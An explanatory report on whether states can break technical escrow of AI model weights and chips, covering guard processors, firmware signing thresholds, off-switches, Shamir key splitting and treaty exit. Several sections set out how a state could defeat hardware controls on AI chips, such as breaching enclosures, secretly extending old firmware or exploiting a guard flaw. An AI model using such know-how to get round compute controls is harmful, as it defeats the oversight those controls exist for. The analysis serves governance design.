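# Can a state break technical escrow? Legal orders, seizure and treaty withdrawal against locked AI models and chips

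## What technical escrow is and what a state can do to it

Technical escrow is a way of making promises about artificial intelligence (AI) harder to break. Someone puts an AI model, the keys to it, or computing capacity under cryptographic or hardware locks that open only on agreed conditions. It is modeled on ordinary escrow, in which an independent third party holds assets for the parties to a contract, as a lawyer may hold a house buyer's deposit until the sale goes through. States are difficult parties to technical escrow because they can give orders to companies, send police into a data center, or withdraw from the treaty that set up the escrow.

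Suppose a state well ahead in AI promises a group of other states that in five years they will receive the weights of one of its models and the right to run more AI chips than they may run now. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who has them and enough chips can run it.) The leading state stores an encrypted copy of the weights in a neutral country today and gives the key to outsiders. It also ships the extra chips to the group today, with a lock that keeps them idle until the fifth year.

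No government is known to have tested an AI escrow between states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) places transfers of finished models and AI chips among the agreements that states could verify with today's tools, as long as the sending state can accept the risk of misuse. The technology for locking them is less mature. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware, enforced limits on chip use and the prevention of model theft among the field's open problems, and calls many of the tools it discusses hypothetical and speculative.

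### Why a government would bind itself

A treaty alone would leave the group depending on whatever the leader wants in year five. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, defines a commitment as credible when adversaries believe that the promiser will uphold it. It identifies two obstacles to that belief. The promiser may grow so strong that penalties that hurt today no longer matter (the power shift problem), or its aims may change because new people take office or the same people change their minds (the type shift problem). In the example, the leader may want something from the group today, such as its restraint in building a rival model. Five years on, the leader may be so far ahead that the group has nothing left to bargain with, and an election may have brought in a government that never liked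 the deal.

Escrow is an attempt at a self-executing commitment, a promise that takes effect without any further act by the promiser. (In treaty law, "self-executing" instead describes a treaty that domestic courts can apply directly.) Law can do a little of this without any hardware. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint of serious non-performance started a countdown, after which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Escrow changes the default in a similar way, because a government that regrets its promise has to act to stop delivery, whereas without escrow it only has to do nothing.

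The drawback is that the leader cannot back out for good reasons either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems' ability to make commitments could prevent recourse when the stakes are high, and could enable extortion and brinkmanship. That warning is about AI agents, but it also applies to technical escrow. If, in year three, the model turns out to be good at designing weapons or a member of the group invades a neighbor, the lock still opens in year five unless its conditions include an exception.

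### The parts of the lock

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Anyone can store the scrambled copy without learning what is in it, so the leader can keep copies in several countries in case one is lost to a fire or a raid.

The group will want to know whether the file contains the promised model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the standard tool for a similar problem, in which a company passes an audit with one model and then serves customers another. The company runs a public procedure on the model m and a random number ρ and publishes the output, com = Commit(m; ρ). The output reveals nothing about the model (cryptographers call this hiding), and nobody can feasibly find a different model that fits the same output (binding). In the example, the group's experts would test the model before the lock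 closes, the leader would publish com, and in year five the group would recompute com from the opened file and check that it matches. The random number has to go into escrow with the weights because the group needs it to recompute com.

With this check, though, the group would learn only after five years that the leader had locked up junk. The encryption should therefore take place somewhere that both sides can inspect. Harack and colleagues describe such a place, a data center under neutral control whose hardware both sides verify, but they add that the main security problems in building one have no publicly known robust solution. Even with inspection, a lock holds only what exists when it closes, so the group may receive exactly the promised file and find that five years of progress have made it nearly worthless.

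The key goes to custodians, meaning any person, company or body that holds a key, part of a key, the encrypted weights or the hardware. One custodian with the whole key would be a tempting target, so the leader would more likely split it into n key shares. Any k of these shares restore the key, while fewer reveal nothing about it. Every custodian and machine is on the territory of some state, called the host state.

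The chips need a different kind of lock because they already sit in the group's own data centers. This lock uses digital signatures. A signature is a number attached to a message that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A chip built for escrow accepts new firmware (the basic software that controls it) only with a valid signature. The same applies to a new operating licence, a time-limited permission without which the chip slows down or stops. The chip can also sign messages itself. In remote attestation, it signs a statement about its hardware and the software it is running, and someone far away checks it.

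All of this depends on the enclosure around the chip, because someone who opens it unnoticed may be able to read out the secrets inside. A tamper-evident enclosure shows traces if someone opens it. A tamper-proof one is meant to keep people out, or to erase its secrets before they get in. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose combining these pieces in flexHEG, a guard processor that sits in a sealed enclosure and checks or limits what an AI chip does. Such a device could also encrypt weights so that only certain approved chips can decrypt them, which would let a group use the model without ever holding a readable copy. Petrie and colleagues think physical security of this standard could take several years to achieve.

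In their design, the guard processor could block the chip unless it installs a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. At that rate, a chip needs about twenty signed updates before a five-year promise falls due, and the signer could refuse to sign any of them.

The last component is the release condition, together with whoever certifies that it has been met. If the condition is only a date, checking it requires no judgment. The leader will probably want more, such as proof that the group has kept its side of the bargain, and someone has to judge whether that proof is sufficient. Hardware does not remove the need for that person. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the governance part of the flexHEG series, considers chips that refuse to deploy a new model until its owner has shared it with particular other parties. It concludes that such a rule is technically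 difficult without a trusted third party acting as an escrow provider, and that states would more likely enforce sharing by other means.

### Early opening and non-delivery

An escrow can fail through early opening, when someone takes what should have stayed locked, or through non-delivery, when the beneficiary (here the group) never gets the contents. A defense against one failure often makes the other worse.

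If all the custodians must agree before the file opens, a single bribed official cannot leak it, but any one custodian can stop delivery by refusing. Harack and colleagues make this point about operating licences. Where a licence requires five keys in five places, destroying any one key ends all future licences, so every key holder in effect has a veto. Requiring fewer custodians to agree brings back the risk of a leak through bribery.

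Enclosures involve the same trade-off. A box that erases its keys when someone drills into it is meant to stop theft, but it also lets an attacker prevent delivery just by drilling. Harack and colleagues also expect that the parties to a neutral data center might each reserve the right to wipe or destroy its machines, for fear that a physical attack would expose their secrets. That seems sensible for a facility that only runs checks, but if the facility held the group's only copy of the weights, this right would let the leader cut off the group's access by destroying that copy.

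Opening the weights too early is irreversible, because nobody can recall a copied file. A chip licence issued too soon does less lasting damage, because it will expire.

### Release escrow and collateral escrow

The running example is a release escrow, which is meant to deliver something to a beneficiary when a condition is met. A collateral escrow holds something valuable that the promiser forfeits if it breaks its promise. For example, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many AI chips in a jurisdiction where it has little control and keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, that jurisdiction might seize or destroy the chips.

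Destroying the locked asset therefore ends a release escrow, but in a collateral escrow it is the penalty. The two also call for different assets. Weights make poor collateral because the promiser keeps its own copy and loses little if the escrowed copy is destroyed, unless forfeiting the weights means giving them to a rival. Chips make better collateral because each chip held abroad leaves the promiser with one fewer at home.

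Patell and Guest model a game in which a state that breaks its promise gains V_D but forfeits collateral worth m. An aggressive state keeps its word only if V_D ≤ m. In the basic version of the game, both restrained and aggressive states accept this penalty, so the other side can't infer a state's intentions from its acceptance. The penalty works only through its size, and the size needed may grow, because an amount that is very large today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made rich.

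A fixed return date is also a problem, because a state can wait until it gets its assets back and then break its promise. Leaving chips abroad indefinitely, with remote access, is meant to prevent this. Patell and Guest concede that a strong enough state might also take its collateral back by force. But the custodian could destroy the chips on the first news of a breach, so the state would have to attack its victim and the custodian at the same time.

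### Five moves and three possible attackers

Against a release escrow a state has five main moves.

| Move | How it can cause early opening | How it can cause non-delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering custodians | They hand over enough key shares to open the file | They obey a ban on releasing their shares |
| Ordering chipmakers | The chipmaker signs firmware that drops the limits | The chipmaker stops signing updates and licences, or signs firmware that disables the chips |
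| Seizing hardware | Engineers extract the key or the weights, if the enclosure fails | The chips or the last copy of the file stay with the state that took them |
| Destroying keys | It cannot | Too few shares survive to restore the key |
| Leaving the treaty | The state stops respecting limits on what it already holds | The state drops its legal duty to deliver |

Leaving the treaty mostly clears the way for the other four actions, and does not itself move any files or unlock any chips. Its effect on the state's hardware depends on who issues the operating licences. Harack and colleagues explain that a state that controls its own licensing system can leave with all its hardware working, whereas one that relies on others for licences may find its chips extremely difficult to switch back on. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state that can manufacture chips also has the slower option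 of going back to making them without guards.

How a party is likely to attack the escrow depends on whether it made the promise or benefits from it. The promising state already has the weights, so it gains nothing by opening the escrow early. It is more likely to be tempted to block delivery, and it is well placed to do so if the chipmaker and some of the custodians answer to its courts. The beneficiary group wants everything sooner, and it has the locked chips on its own soil, where its engineers can work on them for five years.

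A host state might want either outcome. Harack and colleagues note that a host can take a site by force even where another state guards it, as with an embassy, and say every verification scheme must assume this is possible. They are still fairly relaxed about neutral hosts, because they argue that a facility for checking compliance gives its host little power, and that having several in different countries would keep any one host from extracting concessions by threatening a shutdown. That argument applies less well to an escrow vault, which contains what the group wants. The host could try to open the vault for itself or sell its cooperation to either side. Roles can also overlap, as in the example, where the group is both the beneficiary of the promise and the host of the chips.

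No AI escrow has been tested, so the evidence on these moves has to come from analogies, and the useful ones each test mainly one move. Government orders to technology companies are evidence about how states can use custodians and chipmakers. Ukraine's inherited nuclear warheads are evidence about what a state gains by having locked hardware on its territory, and North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is evidence about exit. Escrow accounts and arbitration awards show how states treat money they have promised or pledged. None of these matches the example closely. Nobody can copy a warhead over a network, and a government that takes money from an escrow account can return it later, but it cannot undo the leak of a model.

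## AI chips that obey only several governments together

The flexHEG reports of April 2025 contain the most developed design for a lock that several states control together. In the running example, these chips could keep the group's extra computing power idle until year five. The reports mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, but the full device was still a plan when they appeared. Even if the hardware works as intended, a state would have several ways to escape the lock, most of them involving the signatures that keep the chips running.

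### The guard and its rules

The guard processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in or out. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend routing all of this traffic through the guard, so that it can halt a computation as well as monitor it. They consider the network card a promising place for the guard because a data center can swap that card without redesigning the AI chip.

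The sealed enclosure surrounds both processors. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking what a chip did in the past, but not for enforcing a promise about its future use, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could cut out the guard and keep the chip. For that case, Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to ruin the chip as soon as it detects a break-in, for instance by discharging capacitors into its circuits. The locked chips in the example would need this stronger kind, since the group has them on its own soil for five years. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures available today, though they find it hard to estimate the cost per chip.

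The guard's firmware contains a ruleset that defines which computations the chip may run. One rule might block any training run above a certain amount of computation unless the model passes safety checks. An escrow rule could be much simpler, such as one that keeps the chip from doing anything before a set date. But anyone who can replace the firmware can replace the rule, so the guard has to check who approved each update.

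Petrie and Aarne set out this check as a short program. The guard computes a hash of the new firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then checks the signatures that came with the update, ignoring duplicates and any from signers not on its list. It installs the firmware only if at least k of the n listed signers have validly signed the hash. An update can also change k or the list itself, so the current signers can decide who must approve later updates.

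### Who has to sign

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from the strictest setting, in which k equals n and every signer has to agree. They call the signers approvers and expect them to be major states or blocs. The factory puts the approvers' public keys, which can check signatures but not produce them, into the guard when it assembles the device. Each approver has a veto over new rules. The veto protects an approver against rules aimed at it, but it also means that a new restriction can't take effect until the approver least worried about the risk agrees. Smaller states could share one seat as a bloc.

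The alternative to unanimity is to require only k of n votes, with k below n, and large states may hold several votes each. A state can then block a change only if it holds more than n − k votes. (Aarne and Petrie write n − k, which is one too few, because the other states would still have k votes between them.) If seven of ten votes are needed, a state with three votes can be outvoted. The majority could then slow down a type of chip that mainly this state uses, or press the state to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

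The leader in the example would surely want a veto as well. If the chips needed a new update in year five to unlock them, the leader could then break its promise by refusing to sign it. The release date therefore has to be in the firmware from the first day. Petrie and colleagues describe something similar, a "binding commitment" in which an owner commits its devices to a ruleset for a fixed period and cannot revoke it early. Nobody has to sign anything when the period ends. But the lock needs a clock that the group cannot set forward, and the firmware containing the date has to remain valid for five years.

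### Updates that expire

That last condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because owners who could keep their old firmware indefinitely would never have to accept a stricter rule or a repair. Updates that expire after, say, three months by the guard's own clock are meant to prevent this. For the earliest versions, Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of perhaps one month, so that the approvers can repair bugs quickly.

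With expiry, though, the approvers have to negotiate at every deadline, because all the chips stop if they cannot agree on the next update. An approver that had secretly found a way around the guards on its own chips would have even more leverage, because by refusing to sign it could stop everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

Aarne and Petrie propose letting some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current firmware without changing it. If one signature is enough, an approver could agree to a stricter update in public, secretly extend the old version, and keep using the looser rules in some of its data centers. The chips there could not detect that a newer update existed. If an extension needs more signatures, a few approvers acting together can block it to force concessions. With three approvers and a majority rule, for example, any two can refuse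 to sign and make demands of the third.

Neither problem has a clean solution. Chips could use remote attestation to report which version they are running, but a state might claim that some of its chips were lost in transit and cannot report. Another idea is to keep each approver's signing key in its own guard processor, which would number everything it signs and make conflicting signatures impossible. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that idea to further research.

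Requiring unanimity for changes but only a majority for extensions is still attractive for a release escrow. Suppose the approvers are the leader, the group and one neutral state. Unlocking the chips early would take all three signatures, so the group could not do it without the leader. The firmware would expire only if two approvers refused to extend it, so the leader could not cut off the group without winning over the neutral state. This softens the trade-off between early opening and non-delivery, because the two failures no longer depend on the same number of signatures. It does not remove the trade-off, because repairs also count as changes. If the group's engineers found a bug that opened the lock, the group could veto the repair.

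A further safeguard is a baseline ruleset, which lists computations that the chip always permits, even after its firmware has expired. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. It could allow any computation on a small enough cluster of chips with only a slow outside connection, as well as particular tasks that certain authorities have permanently approved. This would limit the damage if an approver refused to sign. But nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it might stay open for as long as the chips run. Aarne and Petrie doubt that early versions could include a baseline ruleset. They also expect that major states would not accept a fallback that shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

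### What a determined state could still do

Aarne and Petrie claim that the main advantage of such a ruleset is that no participating state can suddenly abandon it. Right after a government denounced the treaty, its own chips would still be enforcing the rules. Under an ordinary treaty, or one that only verifies what states do, the government could immediately use all its computing power for forbidden work.

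Aarne and Petrie do not think states could install such chips and forget about them. They would not entirely trust the enclosures to resist attack without supervision, so somebody would have to track at least some of the chips and inspect them. The factories would need watching too. Every guard would go through automated tests by a party other than its maker, and inspectors would pick perhaps one finished device in a thousand at random and examine it in detail. If a state has slipped n compromised devices into the output and inspectors sample a share p of it, their chance of catching at least one is

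1 − (1 − p)^n.

Sampling one device in a thousand has a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 bad devices. That is a decent deterrent against a state that needs many chips to train a forbidden model. But Aarne and Petrie point out that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model, and sampling at this rate would miss a single bad device 999 times out of 1,000. It therefore protects limits on computing power much better than it protects escrowed weights.

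If two blocs do not trust each other's engineers, each could build its own guard, and the chip would lock whenever the two guards disagreed. A backdoor in one guard would then not be enough to break the rules. However, Petrie and Aarne note that a single compromised guard might be able to sabotage the chip.

Chip-producing states could still gradually leave the arrangement by making unguarded chips, but other states would notice in advance, at least if they were monitoring the factories. Aarne and Petrie add that no single state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and that states could deliberately keep it that way.

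Aarne and Petrie seem more worried about a flaw in the guards that somebody could exploit on a very large number of chips at once. A state that found one could free its own chips, then use the veto that protects it from hostile rules to block the repair, while its rivals remained bound. This possibility alone might make a binding ruleset unacceptable to many key states, and is one reason they think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable.

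### Sharing a model for good

Chips can do little to make an owner hand over a model, since a rule that forces sharing would still need a trusted third party. Aarne and Petrie note that if states enforce sharing by other means, the owner could ask for a reasonable market price.

The hardware becomes more useful once the owner shares the model. Another state could use an encrypted model on its own guarded chips in complete privacy, but could not remove the model's safeguards. Aarne and Petrie write that the leader could not retract a model shared in this way. In the example, the leader might deliver the model on the first day, with a rule that prevents the group's chips from running it before year five.

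The leader cannot take back the file, but the group can run the model only on chips whose firmware has not expired. If enough approvers stopped signing new firmware, the group would own a model that it could not run. To make access permanent, the approvers would have to put the model on the baseline list of computations that the chips always allow. Petrie and colleagues warn that such permissions can be risky, because the full danger of a model may become clear only long after its release. The leader would therefore have to choose between keeping a way to stop a model that turns out to be good at designing weapons and giving the group access that nobody can cut off.

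### Licences and off-switches

An operating licence controls a chip more directly, because the chip runs only while somebody keeps renewing its permission. Petrie and colleagues explain that the licence has to expire because the owner decides which signals reach the chip and could block an order to stop, but cannot forge a new licence.

If every government must sign, each has a veto, but if a licence from any one of five is enough, a chip stops working only if all five refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest the any-one version as a protection against abuse. That version would suit the group from year five onwards, but before then one friendly government could unlock the chips early. Petrie and Aarne would let the approval rules for updates depend on conditions, and a designer could treat licences the same way. The chip could require every signature before the release date and afterwards accept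 any one, including the group's own.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the licence check into the AI chip itself and repeats it in thousands of small circuits called security blocks. When the chip powers up, each block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip passes to the authorizer. The authorizer signs a licence valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse it. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, and each operation uses up one unit. While the allowance is zero, the block disables a small but essential piece of circuitry, such as a switch that routes data across the chip.

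An attacker would have to disable most of these blocks without damaging the circuits around them. In the main design, the blocks store only a public key, so they contain no secret to steal. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use around 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

Petrie designed this mainly to stop a private group with a budget of perhaps a billion dollars from secretly unlocking chips. He treats defending against a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as a more ambitious goal. The group in the example is in the same position as such a state.

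Another weakness of the off-switch is that the chip stops when anything goes wrong, because the switch is designed to prevent unauthorized use. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys that sign licences, the chips would be permanently disabled. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places to guard against this, and a quorum of independent parties to guard against theft of the keys. He also suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to repair a broken connection. But a group that receives its chips in year five would then need permission every few days for as long as it uses them, so the leader could deliver the chips as promised and refuse to renew the licences a year later.

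Escrow is attractive largely because it is meant to release what was promised even if the promiser does nothing, whereas a chip with an off-switch works only if the authorizer keeps issuing licences. An off-switch therefore works well for holding back the extra chips for five years, but it is a poor way to deliver them unless control over the licences passes to the group on the release date. Petrie's main design makes that transfer awkward because it hardwires the public key into the circuit. The designers would have to include a second key for the group from the start, along with some mechanism to determine when the chip accepts it.

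Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guards would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. Retrofitted parts might be ready in two to four years if they fit easily into existing systems. In the meantime, the group could get around a limit on its computing power by buying unguarded chips, if it could find a seller.

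### Chips as collateral

A remote off-switch can also serve as a threat. Patell and Guest propose holding American chips abroad as collateral for a US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. If the hosting jurisdiction also controlled the operating licences, it could punish a breach by disabling the chips remotely.

Patell and Guest think collateral has an advantage over simply spending money to show goodwill. An expense that a state pays whatever it does later is weak evidence of goodwill, because an aggressive state would be just as willing to pay it to gain time until it is strong enough to attack. Collateral at least makes attacking more expensive.

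It is harder to design a pledge that would show which kind of state a rival is dealing with. Their model gives the conditions under which an aggressive state would reveal itself by declining to make the pledge. As before, V_D is its gain from breaking the promise and m the value of the collateral. Let c be the cost of a war now, and r the loss it expects if it never uses its advantage, for example because its rival catches up. The aggressive state declines only if

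m ≥ V_D + c and r ≥ c.

If a state values dominance at 10 and expects to lose 3 in a war, its collateral has to be worth at least 13, compared with 10 if the aim is only to deter. The state must also fear holding back at least as much as it fears war. So the pledge would expose only a government that would rather fight now than hold back later, and would do little to reassure its rivals.

The first practical difficulty is deciding when to return the assets. If the United States can't leave them abroad indefinitely, Patell and Guest suggest returning them only a considerable time after the country reaches a given level of AI. The delay would give rivals a limited period of safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

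The amount is harder to settle, because a pledge large enough to deter may be too large for any government to accept. Patell and Guest propose raising the amount as the American economy grows, so that the pledge doesn't become trivial. They also wonder about pledging prized historical artifacts or other things that AI cannot make more abundant. Raising the amount seems workable as long as the United States keeps paying in, but somebody would have to enforce its promise to do so. Pledged artifacts are hard to take seriously as a restraint on a government that believes it can dominate the world.

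The defense against a state that would take its collateral back by force is to destroy the chips at the first news of a breach. The holder has very little time to act, so it may also destroy them in response to a false report.

Patell and Guest also consider removing the holder altogether. In what they call automatic degradation, evidence of an American first strike would lock or destroy important American assets, for example by cutting power to crucial military data centers. They compare this to an escrow in which the mechanism is its own custodian. Nobody could bribe or invade the mechanism, but an adversary might trigger it with forged evidence of an attack. An override would protect against a disastrous false alarm, but a very powerful state could exploit it. The United States could also build new systems without the trigger, much as a chip-producing state could return to unguarded chips.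 Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and they find it far from obvious that it should.

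## Splitting a key among countries, and destroying a share

The weights in the running example need a key that nobody can use alone before year five. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives the standard method for splitting such a key. Shamir was thinking of accidents and dishonest employees. A state is a harder opponent because it can capture or destroy several shares at once, so whether the split holds depends mainly on how many shares the state can obtain.

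### Hiding a key in a curve

Shamir starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

His own method uses a polynomial instead. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a curve of degree k − 1. The dealer, who splits the key, picks a random curve of that degree whose value at x = 0 is the secret, and gives each custodian one other point on it. Any k custodians can reconstruct the curve and read off the secret.

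Suppose the secret is 5 and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. The dealer picks two random coefficients, say 4 and 3, and gets

q(x) = 5 + 4x + 3x².

The scheme keeps only remainders after division by a prime number, which must be larger than both the secret and the number of shares. Here the prime is 17. The value of q(2), for example, is 25, which leaves a remainder of 8. The five shares are

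q(1) = 12, q(2) = 8, q(3) = 10, q(4) = 1, q(5) = 15.

The first three custodians can recover the secret with a formula that holds for every parabola:

q(0) = 3·q(1) − 3·q(2) + q(3) = 36 − 24 + 10 = 22,

which leaves a remainder of 5. If only the first two cooperate, they get as far as q(0) = 12 + q(3). The missing share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret, so the two of them have learned nothing. Faster computers would not help them. Real keys are far longer numbers, but a share never needs to be longer than the key itself.

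The polynomial used to split the key doesn't encode a release date, so three custodians can collude to open the file today, and in year five it stays locked until three of them act. Splitting the key therefore makes delivery depend on the custodians instead of the leader's goodwill.

### What the threshold can guarantee

Let s be the number of shares that a state controls, either because it holds them or because it can force the custodians to obey. With n shares in total and k needed, the state can open the file alone if s ≥ k. As with votes on chip firmware, it can block delivery if s > n − k, here by destroying its shares so that fewer than k are left. A designer who wants to rule out both needs

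s < k ≤ n − s.

A whole number k can satisfy this only if s is smaller than n − s, so s must be less than half of n. A state that controls half the shares or more can always do at least one of the two.

Shamir recommends n = 2k − 1, where n is the number of shares and k is the number needed to recover the key. The key can then be recovered even if k − 1 shares are destroyed, and it stays secret if k − 1 shares leak. With five shares and a threshold of three, a state that controls two shares cannot reconstruct the key from them, and if it destroys them, the holders of the other three can still recover the key.

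The same condition rules out an escrow in which two rival blocs hold all the shares. Either the group holds at least k shares and can open the file today without the leader, or it holds fewer and the leader can block delivery. Changing k only changes which side has the advantage, and creating more shares doesn't help as long as the same two blocs hold them all.

The designer cannot stop the leader from blocking delivery and also stop the group from opening the file early. Relaxing one of the conditions would not solve this, because the incentives rule out only the opposite dangers: the leader has no reason to open its own file early, and the group has no reason to block delivery.

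So the escrow needs a third party. For example, the leader and the group could hold two shares each and a neutral holder one, with three shares needed to rebuild the key.

| Who acts together | Shares | Can open the file | Can block delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader or the group alone | 2 | No | No |
| The neutral holder alone | 1 | No | No |
| One bloc and the neutral holder | 3 | Yes | Yes |
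| Both blocs | 4 | Yes | Yes |

Neither bloc can do harm alone, but a bloc that can compel the neutral holder can do either kind. The group could obtain the neutral share and open the file early. The leader could order or bribe the neutral holder to withhold the share, or could destroy it. Destroying it would leave each bloc with two shares when three are needed, so the leader would have a veto, as in the two-bloc problem.

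Holding their own shares protects the blocs against the neutral custodian. A custodian with the whole key could, by itself, open the file or lose the key. In the 2+2+1 split it can do neither, and the two blocs can open the file together if the custodian disappears.

Adding neutral holders makes the blocs' task harder. Suppose each bloc has *a* shares and there are *m* neutral holders with one share each. To open the file, a bloc needs the help of *k* − *a* neutral holders. To block delivery, it needs *m* + *a* + 1 − *k* of them. These two numbers add up to *m* + 1, however many shares the blocs hold. With one neutral holder, a bloc has to win over that holder for either purpose. With three, the designer can require two for either purpose, or three to open the file and one to block it. Since a leaked model can't be recalled, the leader would probably push for the second arrangement. The group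 would object that a bloc could then block delivery by winning over a single official.

These formulas assume that the holders are separate. A thief would have to rob three custodians in one country individually, but that country's government could order all three to hand over their shares. Shamir's scheme lets a dealer give some people more shares than others. In his example, a company president with three shares can sign checks alone, while ordinary executives with one share each need two colleagues. A state that can give orders to three custodians is in the same position as the president.

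### The lost election key

Accidentally losing a share can also stop delivery. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society whose members include many of the people who design such schemes, elects its officers with an online voting system called Helios. Helios keeps the votes encrypted and needs several trustees to decrypt the result. On 21 November 2025, IACR (2025) announced that it could not read the outcome of its latest election because one of the three trustees had irretrievably lost a private key.

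The system required all three trustees, so n and k were both 3. The IACR had chosen this so that no two trustees could collude to see individual votes. But it also made n − k zero, so by the formula above (s > n − k), a person with one share could block the result. Two trustees had already submitted their parts of the decryption, which were useless without the third.

The IACR voided the election and started a new one the same day, with the same candidates and eligible voters. It said it would adopt a threshold of two out of three shares and give the trustees a written procedure. The new threshold is the one Shamir recommends for three shares. It allows for one lost key, but two trustees can now collude to read the votes, which the old rule was meant to prevent.

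The lost key shows that requiring every holder's share is fragile even among experts, though an accident in a scholarly society is no evidence of how states would behave. The IACR's members could vote again, but an escrow might have no such remedy. In the running example, only the leader could supply the weights a second time. If the shares disappeared in year four, delivery would again depend on whether the leader still wanted to keep its promise.

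The Helios website showed publicly which trustee had not submitted a part. A similar display in an escrow would show everyone which custodian was holding up delivery, but not why. The IACR called the loss an honest mistake, and a government that wanted to block delivery could claim the same.

A custodian could also hide its refusal by handing in a false share. If the third custodian in the worked example submits 11 instead of 10, the formula gives 6 instead of 5, and nothing in the result shows who lied. The dealer can prevent this by publishing a commitment to each share at the outset, as the leader does for the model. The group also needs to check the dealer at the start. If the leader splits the key itself, it might hand out numbers that do not lie on one curve, and the group would not find out until five years later.

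Spies could also collect shares one at a time over the five years. Shamir proposed replacing the shares at intervals, using a new random curve that passes through the same secret. Shares from different curves do not combine, so a spy who steals two in the first year and one in the third cannot recover the key if the custodians replaced their shares in between. But everyone has to destroy the old shares, and no custodian can prove that it kept no copy. The leader could use the same procedure for sabotage, since a deliberately botched replacement might leave the custodians with shares that no longer restore the key.

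### Who could be neutral

The closest existing model for a neutral custodian is probably a uranium store in Kazakhstan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, keeps a reserve there of low-enriched uranium, which is used to make fuel for most nuclear power plants. According to the IAEA's announcement of the project, the reserve is a last resort for member states that cannot get the uranium on the market, from another state or in any other way. An IAEA factsheet (2017) explains that the agency's Director General decides whether a request meets criteria approved by its Board of Governors. The country must have had supply to a nuclear power plant disrupted and be in good standing with the agency's inspectors.

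This is a sensible way to set up a release condition. Governments negotiate the criteria once, before anyone knows which government will need the uranium, and an official applies them later. An AI escrow could work similarly, with an official certifying in year five that the group had met its obligations. But that official would be under much more pressure than anyone handling a request for reactor fuel, and might have to rule against a government that pays part of the agency's budget.

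An agreement that took effect in January 2017 sets out Kazakhstan's duties as host. The official French text, the IAEA's *Accord entre l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique et le gouvernement de la République du Kazakhstan* (2017), places the uranium in the agency's legal possession and under its control. The agency's property is immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other interference, whether by court order, administrative act or new legislation. The agency may put its own locks and seals on the property. Nobody may enter the store without the Director General's consent, except in three situations.

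Kazakh regulators may enter for safety and security inspections, and the company that runs the site may do its contractual work. The authorities may also enter if an actual or threatened emergency requires immediate action. The operator must record every such entry and promptly report it to the agency.

These exceptions are reasonable for uranium. The store holds 60 cylinders, each containing about 1.5 tonnes of material, which are too heavy to remove unnoticed during a fire inspection. But a key share is a number that an intruder could copy in seconds, and the agency might find nothing out of place afterwards. An agreement to host a key share would need much narrower exceptions, or the share would have to be kept in a device that even the host's inspectors could not open without leaving a trace.

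The remedies are also slow. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016), the law that approved the host agreement, sends disputes to three arbitrators if negotiation fails. Each side picks one, and those two choose the third. If a side fails to appoint its arbitrator, or the two cannot agree on a third, the President of the International Court of Justice can make the appointment, but only after six months in each case. A host that wanted to delay could therefore keep the tribunal from forming for about a year. A late ruling still has some value for property that stays where it is, but little once somebody has copied a share.

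Another weakness is that the agreement can expire. It runs for ten years and renews for another ten unless one side gives notice at least a year before the end. If one side commits a serious breach, the other can end the agreement with a year's notice. The text Kazakhstan ratified at least provides for an orderly departure, since the clauses needed for winding up stay in force and Kazakhstan must pay to move the uranium abroad if its own breach caused the move. An escrow with a release date five years away could fit inside one term. A longer escrow would need a rule about where the share goes if the host no longer wants it.

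Nobody seems to have drawn on the reserve so far. *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений*, an article in a Kazakh newspaper (Вологодская, 2026), reports that in January 2026 the store held 90 tonnes of material in 60 cylinders, its full capacity. That suggests the bank has never had to deliver against anyone's wishes. The host has also had little reason to take the material. The reserve is enough to fill one standard reactor, and Вологодская notes that the plant once kept more than ten times as much nuclear material in its own production stocks. The agreement may be well drafted, but its record so far is little evidence of whether it would restrain a host that badly wanted the material.

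Moving the uranium also depends on the host's neighbors. The IAEA board approved a transit agreement with Russia along with the host agreement, and China later signed one too, as World Nuclear News reported in *Chinese transit assured for LEU Bank*. A key share can be sent over any phone line or carried in a diplomat's pocket, so a hostile neighbor would find it much harder to stop delivery, but the share is also easier to steal.

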